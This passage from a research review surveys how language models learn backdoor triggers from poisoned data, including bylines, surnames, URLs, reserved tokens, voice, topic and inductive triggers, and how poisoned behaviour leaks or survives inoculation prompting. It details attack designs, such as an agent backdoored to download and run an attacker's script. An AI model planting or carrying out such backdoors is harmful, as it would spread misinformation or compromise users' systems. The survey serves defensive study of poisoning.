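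Deleting the warning token would also disable Safe Beam Search, which needs the token's probability at every step. A hosted service can reject the token in prompts and still calculate that probability, but the developer of an open model cannot stop users from entering it.

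## Bylines, names and URLs as triggers

Unlike a reserved token, a byline is made of ordinary tokens that appear in many other places in the model's training data. It shares tokens and associations with other names, so a payload attached to one name might also be triggered by names the attacker never used.

Which prompts activate the backdoor depends on what the model has tied the payload to. In the invented example of Tomas Verrick, the recipe columnist, the model might connect Corvell salt with the letters of his name or with the man himself. A prompt about a tax lawyer with the same name would activate the backdoor only if the payload is tied to the name, while one that describes the columnist without naming him would activate it only if the payload is tied to the man. Deleting the name from prompts would stop the backdoor only in the first case.

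### Author lines in source code

Attackers could aim a backdoor at particular authors well before today's chatbots. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked programs that suggest code as a programmer types. They wanted insecure suggestions, such as the weak encryption mode ECB, to appear only in files from a chosen project or developer. The attacker could not edit those files, so the trigger had to be something already in them.

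Schuster and colleagues therefore searched the top of each file for strings that were common in the target's code and rare elsewhere. Many of these strings were metadata, such as a copyright notice that can identify a company or a "Written by" line with an email address that can identify a developer. In one project, most files had the author's email address near the top. The poisoned files contained both such a string and the insecure choice, while matching files without the string contained a secure one.

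The table shows how often the insecure choice became the top suggestion of a model based on GPT-2. The attacker only added files to the training data in one version of the attack and fine-tuned the finished model in the other.

| Insecure choice | Files added: target | Files added: other code | Fine-tuned: target | Fine-tuned: other code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption mode | 49.5% | 22.0% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
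| Connection protocol | 46.3% | 25.0% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| Password protection | 37.7% | 25.4% | 71.5% | 0.1% |

Before the attack, none of these rates was above 4%. Fine-tuning confined the payload almost entirely to the target, but an attacker who could only publish files also affected a good deal of other code. Results varied more for a second program. Adding files made the insecure protocol that program's top suggestion in 96.7% of target files and 11.7% of others, but the same attack on the encryption mode failed completely.

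In one case study, a string with no information about who wrote the code was enough to act as a trigger. For a project called basicRAT, the search picked out a standard line declaring the text encoding, followed by two line breaks and an empty comment. After the attacker fine-tuned the model with this pattern, the model's confidence in ECB rose to 100% in that project and fell from 5.2% to 0.7% elsewhere.

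Schuster and colleagues checked that their models had learned more than whole lines. The models still made the insecure suggestion when a new file used a project's name in a line that was absent from the poisoned files. But the attack would miss a developer who left out the usual author line and affect a stranger who copied it. The strings also identified their targets imperfectly. Even when the search could use comments, three strings covered more than half the files in only about 60% of the projects.

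### A surname and its ending

In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) used a person's name as a trigger in machine translation. They replaced "him" or "her" in English sentences with the surname Brunson and put an insult in the German translations. They poisoned 0.02% of 4.5 million sentence pairs, or about 900. The trained model produced the insult for 90.3% of standard test sentences containing the name.

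It also did so for 88.3% of 1,000 real, unedited tweets that mentioned a Brunson. The tweets presumably concerned several people with that surname, but the poisoned sentences contained nothing about any particular Brunson, so they did not train the model to distinguish between them. A payload attached to a byline in this way would also affect the author's namesakes.

The position of the name mattered when the payload was a whole sentence. In the most effective version, Chen and colleagues trained the model on two-word inputs, each a random word followed by the name. The model produced the attacker's sentence for 99.5% of test sentences that began with the name, but for 28.5% of those that ended with it. A byline normally comes first, so the same pattern in documents would help an attacker. But a translation model of this kind processes the whole input before it produces any output, so the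 result may not carry over to a model that processes text from left to right.

Chen and colleagues then looked for words that had become triggers without being poisoned. Their tokenizer split Brunson into "Brun" and "son", and split Watson and Jackson the same way.

| Poisoned names | Poisoned examples of each | New triggers | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunson | 1,000 | 0 | 90.3% |
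| Brunson, Watson | 1,000 | 0 | 91.6% |
| Brunson, Watson, Jackson | 1,000 | 12 | 83.2% |
| Brunson, Watson, Jackson | 2,000 | 51 | 81.8% |
| Brunson, Watson, Jackson | 3,000 | 58 | 79.9% |

Training on "Brunson" alone produced no new triggers, even with 10,000 examples. With three names that shared an ending, the ending predicted the insult as well as any full name did, and the model began to respond to the ending. Most of the new triggers Chen and colleagues list, such as "boson" and "rememberson", are not names. This is strong evidence that the model had learned a piece of text rather than an identity.

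A backdoor trained on one byline should therefore rarely fire on names that share only part of it. The risk grows when the attacker uses several similar bylines, perhaps to make the poisoned documents look less repetitive. URLs have even more parts in common, since all of a site's pages share a domain and many unrelated sites share words or endings. If an attacker poisoned several domains containing "health", for example, that word might become part of the trigger. This is an inference from the surname results, since Chen and colleagues did not test URLs.

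### One user called Michael

More recent language models can tie a payload to a single first name. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. Earlier research found that a model can pick up another model's habits from such data if both started as the same model.

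In this case, the new copy never answered Michael in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else, including users with four other names, two of which were absent from the training data. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German answers to Michael.

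Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of credit. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so either could account for the German. The task takes up much more of the text, and the model attributes the effect to it. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing numbers, so the German never appears there. The clean lists show the same task without the effect, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simplified model, the fraction of the behavior that the name brings out is

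$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%, but adding unrelated ones ($q=0$) leaves it at 3%.

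For a forged byline, similar articles by other people could serve the same purpose as the clean lists and help the model single out the name. Clarke and colleagues only fine-tuned models, mostly two small ones, so the size of this effect in pretraining is unknown. Every example with the name Michael was poisoned, so the experiment does not show what clean articles under the same byline would do.

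The model is unlikely to have learned an identity here, because nothing in the data described Michael. But the researchers did not test similar strings such as "Michelle" or "Mike", so they did not establish that only the exact name works. When they used a whole system prompt as the trigger for misaligned behavior, a similar prompt also triggered part of it.

A name's existing associations can also affect how easily a model learns it as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained one model to answer five users in five different languages. With names that suited the languages, such as Pierre for French and Dmitri for Russian, it learned all five pairings. With common American names, it learned only German and French. Each result held in all three training runs, although the model's Swahili was repetitive. An attacker might find it easier to attach medical misinformation to a name that the model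 already associates with medicine.

A citation can be a narrow trigger too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer "BENIGN" after the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites a section of an internet standard. The researchers tested 42 phrases, including other standards, other sections and small changes of spelling, and found that the backdoor generalized more narrowly than they had expected. They had thought that any technical authority followed by a section number would activate it.

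### A trigger that appears in no training document

A tag's meaning can still link it to a payload. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) calls a backdoor inductive if neither the trigger nor the payload appears in the training data, so the model has to work out both from what it already knows.

The main example uses the Terminator films. In the first, set in 1984, Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine that comes to kill someone. In the sequels, he plays one that protects people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on the protector's benevolent goals. When a prompt then gave the year as 1984, which the fine-tuning data never mentioned, the model adopted the killer's goals.

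In another experiment, the triggers were strings of digits with a US president's number in a fixed position. For example, "57201609" contains 16 and stood for Abraham Lincoln, the sixteenth president. The researchers left some presidents out of training and tested whether the model would play them when given their numbers. Some training runs failed, but in the others, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data, with no corresponding change in the training loss.

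The string "1984" worked as a trigger because the model connected the year with a film and the film with a character. It cannot have acquired its effect by appearing next to malicious text in the fine-tuning data. This is the best evidence in this area that a trigger can depend on an identity and not only on a string. The presidents are a mixed case because the trigger depends on both. The model had to find a pattern in the digits and then use historical information to identify the president.

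The poisoned share misses these cases because it counts only malicious documents that carry the tag. No malicious documents carried the year 1984, so the formula predicts no effect. Similarly, someone could check every document under an author's name and find nothing wrong if the documents that created the backdoor were about a related person. Made-up domains that never appeared in training had already changed test scores in the MeCo experiments, but the effect was small and nobody intended harm.

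Betley and colleagues also show that training on harmless facts can make a model adopt an identity. They wrote 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which identifies him on its own. A model fine-tuned on them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave these examples distinctive formatting and mixed them with ordinary ones, which made up 97% of the data. The formatting became a trigger for the persona, which now appeared only when a prompt was formatted the same way.

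A simpler experiment helps explain why the model went beyond the facts. After fine-tuning on 208 bird names that have been out of use since the 19th century, GPT-4.1 behaved as if it were living then. When asked how many states the US has, it answered 38. The training data fit a 19th-century speaker and a modern speaker who uses old bird names equally well. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model behaved like the first because its pretraining data contained many 19th-century speakers and probably none of the other kind. They offer this explanation after the fact and do not claim that it would predict new cases.

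Clarke and colleagues tied this persona to a user's name. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael received an old bird name, then added 20,000 in which other users received current ones. The share of 19th-century answers to Michael's unrelated questions rose from 8.1% to 71.9%. The true figures are probably lower, because the model that scored the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers from another model that the scoring model had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

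A forged byline could work in the same way. If several hundred harmless articles under one name all fit a certain kind of writer, the model may infer what that writer is like and then produce content that was in none of the articles. A filter that checks each article separately would find little to flag. Betley and colleagues say they did not study realistic attacks on pretraining, where the articles under that name would be mixed with far more text.

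### Triggers defined by topic or by wording

A trigger can also be a subject, however the user phrases it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared these triggers, called semantic, with syntactic ones, which consist of particular words. The attacker wanted the model to write negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Any question on the subject activated a semantic trigger, while a syntactic trigger also required the question to contain words such as "truck" or "honestly". The attacker built the model and could poison from 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data.

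Another model scored the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. The unmodified model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.13. Scores are averages over the three subjects and four poisoning levels.

| Trigger | How the attacker trained the model | Negativity |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Trigger words spread over the prompt | 0.21 |
| Words | Trigger words with adjusted embeddings | 0.22 |
| Subject | Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers | 0.21 |
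| Subject | Direct preference optimization on the model's own answers | 0.29 |
| Subject | Fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4 | 0.37 |

Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias, but the table supports this only weakly. The strongest attack used answers from a more capable model, which the others did not, and plain supervised fine-tuning on a subject did no better than trigger words. Its average of 0.21 also depends on the runs with no clean data. When half the data or less was poisoned, it scored between 0.11 and 0.17, close to the unmodified model. Attempts to make the model more positive moved the score by 0.03 at most, since the model was already fairly positive.

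The comparison also does not separate responses to a person from responses to a name. Questions about Joe Biden nearly always include "Biden", so the model could have learned to respond to the word. Abortion is a better test of meaning because people can discuss it in more varied terms. It produced the lowest scores of the three subjects in the strongest attack without added text, between 0.20 and 0.25, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for the other two. The lower scores would fit a model that relies partly on names, but the subjects also differ in other ways.

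*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compares meaningful and meaningless triggers more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. The system message before each conversation was a rare persona, a date in 2031, a random code or a string of digits. An added penalty kept the model's default persona unchanged during training. With this penalty, all four triggers scored between 56.6 and 65.4 on how well the bad behavior was confined to its trigger, so a random code worked about as well as a persona.

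### A voice as the trigger

Every trigger so far was something a person could type. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used a person's voice. Their experiments involve fine-tuning speech models and are only an analogy to authorship. The attacker controls the fine-tuning and hands over the compromised model, which someone who publishes forged articles cannot do.

The attack first trains the model to tell 251 speakers apart while it continues to learn transcription. It then trains the model on 20 minutes of the target's voice with false transcripts, along with correctly transcribed speech by other people. Only two minutes of the target's audio need to be real recordings, and a voice-cloning program supplies the rest. Afterwards, the model writes "I am hacked" whenever the target speaks.

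With the actress Judi Dench as the target, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of real recordings for the model Whisper-medium and 97.0% for the model Parakeet. The false-positive rates on other speakers were 1.7% and 0%. These were the best cases, and for four other actors the success rate on Whisper-medium was between 49.9% and 67.7%. Further training on clean speech almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper, but did not always remove it from a model that combines speech with a general language model.

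The test recordings came from different sessions, with different words, so the model had learned something that stays with the speaker rather than simply memorizing a sound clip. Other findings suggest that it learned a set of acoustic features and not a complete sense of who was speaking. Limiting the sound to the range of a telephone line cut the average success rate to 53.2%, although people can still recognize a familiar voice on the telephone. For one target, Naomi Watts, the model also wrote the payload for 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar voices. Similarity did not fully explain the errors, which often came from a few speakers.

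The closest equivalent in text is an author's style, since anyone can add or remove a byline. Fan and colleagues found, using Guardian articles, that language models retain information about style. But information inside a model does not necessarily make a good trigger. Without the first phase, a simple classifier could still identify the target speaker from Whisper's internal state about 98% of the time. Yet when the payload was to reverse the meaning of the speaker's words, leaving out that phase reduced success from 35.0% to 12.6%.

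Krčo and colleagues point out that nobody can see this trigger in a transcript. A trigger based on writing style would be similarly hard to find by searching for names, because a few pasted paragraphs by the author might activate it even with the byline removed.

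## Reserved tokens and natural-language tags compared

How easily an attacker can write a tag does not determine how well a model learns it as a trigger. In the closest published comparison of trigger learning, Hu and colleagues attached the same payload to an ordinary string and to a very rare one.

### One payload, two triggers

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to post-train each model as an agent that carries out requests on a command line. This post-training used about 144,000 example answers, 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. They repeated each of these runs with three random seeds.

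The payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, where the attacker can replace the script at any time. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. The rare trigger was a row of ten small periods from East Asian typography, which does not occur in normal text.

The table gives the success rates of the finished models, averaged over the three seeds.

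| Parameters | Ordinary string: single attempt | Ordinary string: at least once in 32 | Rare string: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Both triggers worked better in larger models, but the results varied a lot between seeds. With the ordinary string, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over 32 attempts. At 4 billion parameters, the gap between the triggers was much larger than this variation. The worst ordinary-string model reached 87.9% and the best rare-string model 20.0%.

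Counting at least one success in 32 attempts as a success makes the gap look smaller than it is. In the largest model, the ordinary string was about 9 times as successful by that measure but 28 times as successful on a single attempt.

The rare string's successes also clustered on certain prompts. It produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, 32 independent attempts would have produced it at least once on about 44% of them. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching many different prompts than from repeating one.

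A test of the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor. Before post-training, the three largest models produced the payload for the ordinary string on between 1.3% and 85.0% of prompts over 32 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, all three did so on more than 83%. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained models had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts. Clean examples taught them the format, and the backdoor then began to work. The later stages of training changed little.

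### Stating a rule and giving examples

These figures come from the poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. The conversations that demonstrated the rule did much worse. In the largest model, they reached 3.2% over 32 attempts and 0.1% on a single attempt with the ordinary string, and 0.0% over 32 attempts with the rare string.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of replying, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite. A stated rule teaches something more like a fact, which clean conversations don't correct. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the prose came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, and the greater variety may have helped.

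A forged article normally demonstrates the pairing between a byline and a behavior without stating it. For example, a recipe with the byline Ines Tarrow might recommend Corvell salt. The weak results for demonstrations may not apply to bylines, because the poisoned conversations used different chat formats from the finished model, while a prompt that opens with a byline looks much like the start of a forged article.

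An attacker could also state the rule by publishing articles about Tarrow's enthusiasm for Corvell salt. Those articles would not need Tarrow's byline, so the poisoned share would not include them.

### Unseen paths and a missing control

The test paths were new to the model, but they worked at least as well as paths from the poisoned documents. In the largest model, the single-attempt rate was 50.9% for new paths and 50.0% for paths from the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a pattern rather than a list of paths.

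It is less certain that the company's name was the essential part of that pattern. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the payload, and after post-training the poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary command-line tasks. When the researchers removed the rare string from its test prompts or replaced it with a harmless identifier, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. They report no such control for the ordinary string, such as repeating the same requests with another company's name in the path.

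This control matters because the requests resembled the payload, which downloads and runs a remote script. One request asks the agent to set up a group of servers "using the remote setup script", and one of the published poisoned documents presents the command as an installation step. The model may have learned to use the command for setup requests in general, in which case the company's name explains only part of the 92.7%.

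### Smaller doses

The main runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses of the rare string in the largest model, using one seed. Over 32 attempts, the success rate was 20.0% with the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. They attribute the higher rate at 2,500 than at 50,000 to noise.

Another run suggests that this noise can be large. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens. The three models of that size in the main experiment averaged 4.0%, although they had about ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens.

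The ordinary string has no demonstrated advantage when few documents are poisoned. With 250 documents, it failed at all three model sizes, and the rare string failed at both sizes tested. With 2,500, the ordinary string had no effect on the two smaller models by the end of post-training. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make a model write gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can teach a model an exact command through either of these triggers.

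### The task changed along with the trigger

The path was part of a setup request, where running a script is a natural response. The rare string was in a support ticket, message or log attached to an unrelated task, such as checking the dates of some files. Hu and colleagues excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything, because such tasks might have worked as triggers on their own.

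The next table gives the largest model's success over 32 attempts for each combination of trigger and task.

| Trigger in the prompt | Setup request | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Path with the company's name | 92.7% | Not reported |
| Rare string | Not reported | 10.5% |
| Neither | Not reported | 1.0% or less |

The trigger and the task changed together, so either could explain the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. Moving the rare string into the request barely helped, but the task was still unrelated. A request to check file dates would normally call for a different command. A fair comparison would need the rare string in setup requests and the path in unrelated tasks.

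Neither the rare string nor the file path is a metadata tag. The rare string consists of Unicode characters that anyone can type, and it has no reserved entry in the vocabulary. A file path matters to the agent's task, whereas a byline is often irrelevant to what the user wants done. Hu and colleagues provide good evidence that a trigger in ordinary characters can survive post-training and generalize to strings the model has never seen, but they don't establish that a byline is a stronger trigger than a reserved token.

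### Rare triggers when the task stays the same

When the task is the same, rarer triggers tend to work better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, fine-tuned three small models that summarize computer code. The trigger was a line of code that never runs, and they varied only one word in it. They tested 96 words, each of which appeared in 0.1% to 1% of the training samples.

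Rarer words gave higher success rates in all three models, although the correlations were modest (−0.11, −0.22 and −0.40) and the weakest could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tried six symbols that never appeared in the clean data, and these did better than the average word in 17 of 18 runs. Wang and colleagues reason that a rare word has fewer competing associations. A reserved token that the developer uses sparingly would have the same advantage.

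In the same experiments, longer triggers worked better, which favors bylines because a byline usually has several tokens while a reserved token is only one. In one model, adding six to ten words to the trigger gave an average success rate of 29.6%, compared with 2.4% for one to five. But triggers with varying wording worked less well than fixed ones, so a byline would work best if it were written the same way every time.

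A trigger can also fail because one of its parts is too common. In *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), the researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models that predict DNA sequences. One model's tokenizer split a trigger into two tokens. The researchers had removed this pair from the clean training data, so it appeared only in poisoned samples. Yet the backdoor never worked, even when 2% of the training samples were poisoned.

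The trigger's second token was the third most common token in the corpus, with about 31 million occurrences, while the full two-token trigger occurred only about 27,000 times. Koilakos and colleagues found that the model relied mainly on the second token to predict what came next, so the clean examples outweighed the poisoned ones. Two other triggers that ended in rarer tokens worked in the same model.

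The failed trigger worked in a second model, whose tokens were single DNA letters and therefore extremely common, so token frequency alone can't explain the failure. It also matters whether the model uses the whole trigger or only its last part.

An invented byline made of common words could have the same problem, even if no real author has that name. The poisoned share is calculated for the whole tag, so it would not reflect this kind of dilution. A reserved token avoids the problem because it has no parts that occur elsewhere. But this evidence comes from one failed trigger in a DNA model, and language models have learned many triggers made of common word pieces.

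Rarity can also be a disadvantage in distillation, where a developer trains a second model on the first one's output. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that backdoors carried over better when their trigger words were frequent in the text used for distillation. Names would appear in such text naturally, but a backdoor triggered by a reserved token would probably not carry over if the developer's software removed the token from the output.

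### The two kinds of tag side by side

In this table, "measured" means that someone has tested the point in at least one model, and "inferred" means that it follows from how tags and tokenizers work. None of the measurements comes from a poisoned tag in pretraining. Precision means how rarely the payload appears when neither the tag nor a similar one is present.

| | Reserved token | Natural-language tag |
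|---|---|---|
| Who can write it | The developer's software, and outsiders if the tokenizer converts typed names (measured in chat models) | Anyone can type a byline, and outsiders can add comments under another site's URL (measured for comments) |
| Dilution by clean uses | Only by clean documents that the developer gave the token (inferred) | By genuine documents with the tag, and possibly by other uses of its parts (measured in code and DNA models) |
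| Precision | High, because ordinary text should not contain the token (inferred) | From under 1% to about 25% false activations, depending on the attack (measured) |
| Spread to similar tags | To ordinary tokens with similar embeddings (measured for chat markers) | To names with shared endings or related meanings (measured) |
| Who activates it | The developer's software, possibly on every request (inferred) | Users in their own requests, or text that an agent reads (measured for file paths and planted strings) |
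| Whether software can strip it from input | Yes, by refusing to convert typed names (measured in chat models) | Only by also deleting names and addresses that users need (inferred) |

The clearest difference is access, since a parser can protect a reserved token but not a byline. Precision is harder to compare, because the figures come from very different attacks. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), one-word triggers made agents misbehave on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary requests. With two-word triggers, the rate fell to 0.2% to 0.3%, and the attack still worked on more than 94% of requests containing the trigger. A full name should therefore be a more precise trigger than a surname. But these agents had a backdoor from fine-tuning, while Schuster and colleagues' figure of about 25% comes from an attacker who could only add files to the training data.

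Poisoning a larger share of the training data can make a trigger less precise. Koilakos and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger DNA model, poisoning different fractions of the training sequences that contained a certain kind of site. At 20%, the exact trigger worked on 91.4% of prompts, and natural sequences resembling it worked on 5.2%. At 100%, these rates rose to 99.6% and 32.0%. This resembles the loss of near-trigger accuracy that Souly and colleagues saw when they trained on fully poisoned batches.

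A backdoor trained on one name can spread to names with related meanings as well as similar spellings. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases such as "President Biden". In an 8-billion-parameter model, phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered compliance, on up to 97% of requests, although neither man was in the poisoned data. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalized to prominent American politicians.

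That conclusion may be too strong, because random words had a median success rate of 53% with the same base model and payload. Part of the 97% therefore probably reflects a general weakening of the model's refusals. Still, a defender who finds a backdoor on one author's name should also test the names of similar authors. A meaningless reserved token has no obvious equivalents to test, but a defender can search for ordinary tokens with similar embeddings.

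Telling the model to ignore a tag may not be a substitute for removing it. Jia and Wu added an instruction to ignore the note beside each answer, but two of their models still followed misleading notes on 97% and 100% of questions. Removing a reserved token barely affects users, since they rarely need to type one, but removing bylines would prevent them from asking for an author's style or discussing the author's work.

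Some tags combine the two kinds, like the URLs that Fan and colleagues put between reserved markers. If the parser works correctly, an attacker who types a newspaper's URL in an article can't produce the markers around it. The model could then learn to treat marked URLs differently from typed ones, though nobody has tested whether it does. The markers would not help against an attacker who publishes on the newspaper's own site, because the developer's software would put them around the genuine URL.

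When two tags conflict, a model may follow the more explicit one. Jia and Wu put the label "(Correct answer)" on the right option and their high reward on a wrong one. One model followed the reward on only 13.8% of questions, compared with about 97% without the label. A trusted domain might similarly weaken the effect of a forged byline. But "correct answer" directly contradicts a misleading reward, while a domain and a byline can both be true of the same article.

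### No direct test of a poisoned tag

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the tag field of a model trained on metadata. Jia and Wu come closest, but they fine-tuned already trained models, their experiment had no attacker, and their notes marked answers instead of documents.

Gao and colleagues' method, which uses tags for most of pretraining and ends with a cooldown, would be a natural starting point. A researcher could train the same model three times on the same clean and poisoned documents. The poisoned documents would share a URL in the tag field in the first run, a reserved token in the second and a byline in the body in the third. Varying the number of clean documents with each tag would test whether the share of a tag's documents that are poisoned predicts the attack's success rate. All three models would get the same requests, unlike in Hu and colleagues' comparison,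 where the task changed along with the trigger.

The experiment would also need a model trained without poison, because a tag can influence a model that has never learned to use it. Jia and Wu found that a model fine-tuned only on general instructions, with no reward notes, still followed a misleading note on 59.7% of questions. Without that comparison, a researcher could mistake the effect of a tag's ordinary meaning for the effect of the attack.

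## Whether poisoned content stays behind its tag

If poisoned content appears without its tag, it reaches people who never asked for the tagged source, but the developer may also notice it in ordinary tests.

Even slight leakage can do more harm than the trigger. Suppose 100 of every million requests include the byline Ines Tarrow, and 90 of those produce the payload. If 0.1% of the other requests also produce it, leakage adds about 1,000 cases. A developer who tries 1,000 prompts without the byline would then have about a 63% chance of seeing the payload at least once, whereas without leakage such prompts would never reveal it.

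Training on a poisoned document $x$ with the tag $c$ raises $p(x\mid c)$, but does not directly constrain $p(x)$, the probability that the model produces $x$ without the tag. That probability also depends on the rest of the training data and on how the model generalizes, so training on tagged documents does not by itself determine whether the payload leaks.

### Bad behavior that waits for a cue

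Models fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws can misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing in harmless data prevents it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code combined with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In half of the tests, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to write its answer inside a Python string, which made the prompt look a little like the insecure code data.

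| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In earlier tests, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time without a coding cue and 65% of the time with one. The experiments differed, so the comparison is rough, but a small amount of harmless data seems to have removed nearly all of the misalignment without a trigger and much less of the misalignment with one.

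Training on harmless data afterwards weakened the triggered behavior much more. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The coding prompt then produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

They also built a dataset in which the subject determined whether the text was harmful. Every fish or seafood recipe included something poisonous, and every other recipe was safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts from a user bored on a fishing trip and to 4.3% of questions about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. Neither prompt asks for a recipe, so the bad behavior had spread from fish recipes to other conversations about the sea, but it did not appear when the same prompts left out the sea.

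GPT-4.1 leaked more, giving some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when fish recipes made up only 10% of the dataset, and more at 30%. All the fish recipes were poisoned in every run, so only the poisoned fraction of the whole dataset changed. The experiments with 250 documents showed that this fraction has little effect on how well a trigger works, but it seems to affect leakage. A few hundred forged articles would make up far less than 10% of a pretraining corpus, so we expect them to cause only slight leakage, though no one has measured it at that scale.

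### Training under a prompt that excuses the behavior

Some developers label bad training data to confine what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, they pair every bad example with a prompt that requests or excuses the behavior, then omit the prompt when the model is in use. The prompt already makes the bad behavior likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it acts in general. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has adopted the method to train its Claude models after finding that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

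They applied inoculation to the Hitler dataset of Betley and colleagues, in which distinctive formatting triggers the persona. During training they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then used the trigger formatting to ask the models their names. Models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Of ten inoculated models, seven did so at most 1% of the time when there was no system prompt, and inoculation failed completely in one.

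Restoring the inoculation prompt brought the rate to nearly 100% in the nine models that had not failed, well above the original 31%. Other system prompts also brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs. With the "be funny" prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. When training used a different inoculation prompt, which mentioned a well-known person of the 20th century, only very similar prompts triggered the persona.

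In another experiment, the inoculation prompt described GPT-4.1 as a malicious, evil assistant during training on insecure code. Afterwards, a system prompt describing it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI" led it to give misaligned answers. The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Two changes to the training data narrowed or weakened the trigger. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers that it had written under the inoculation prompt, only that exact prompt produced misaligned answers, at a rate of 11.6%. The rate was 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the exact prompt was 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same answers. An attacker's articles would resemble the training data that produced the higher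 rates, since the model being trained did not write them and they need not contain reasoning.

Opposite instructions may work as triggers because they put the model in an internal state similar to the one the training prompt produces. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal state on test prompts with its state on the training prompt. The more similar the two states were, the more of the suppressed behavior returned, and their similarity predicted this return better than similarity in the prompts' wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in two sizes of one model, Qwen2.5.

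If bylines behave similarly, a request for a recipe "nothing like Ines Tarrow's" might activate the backdoor tied to her name, because the model might react to the name regardless of the instruction around it.

### Any fixed text can become a condition

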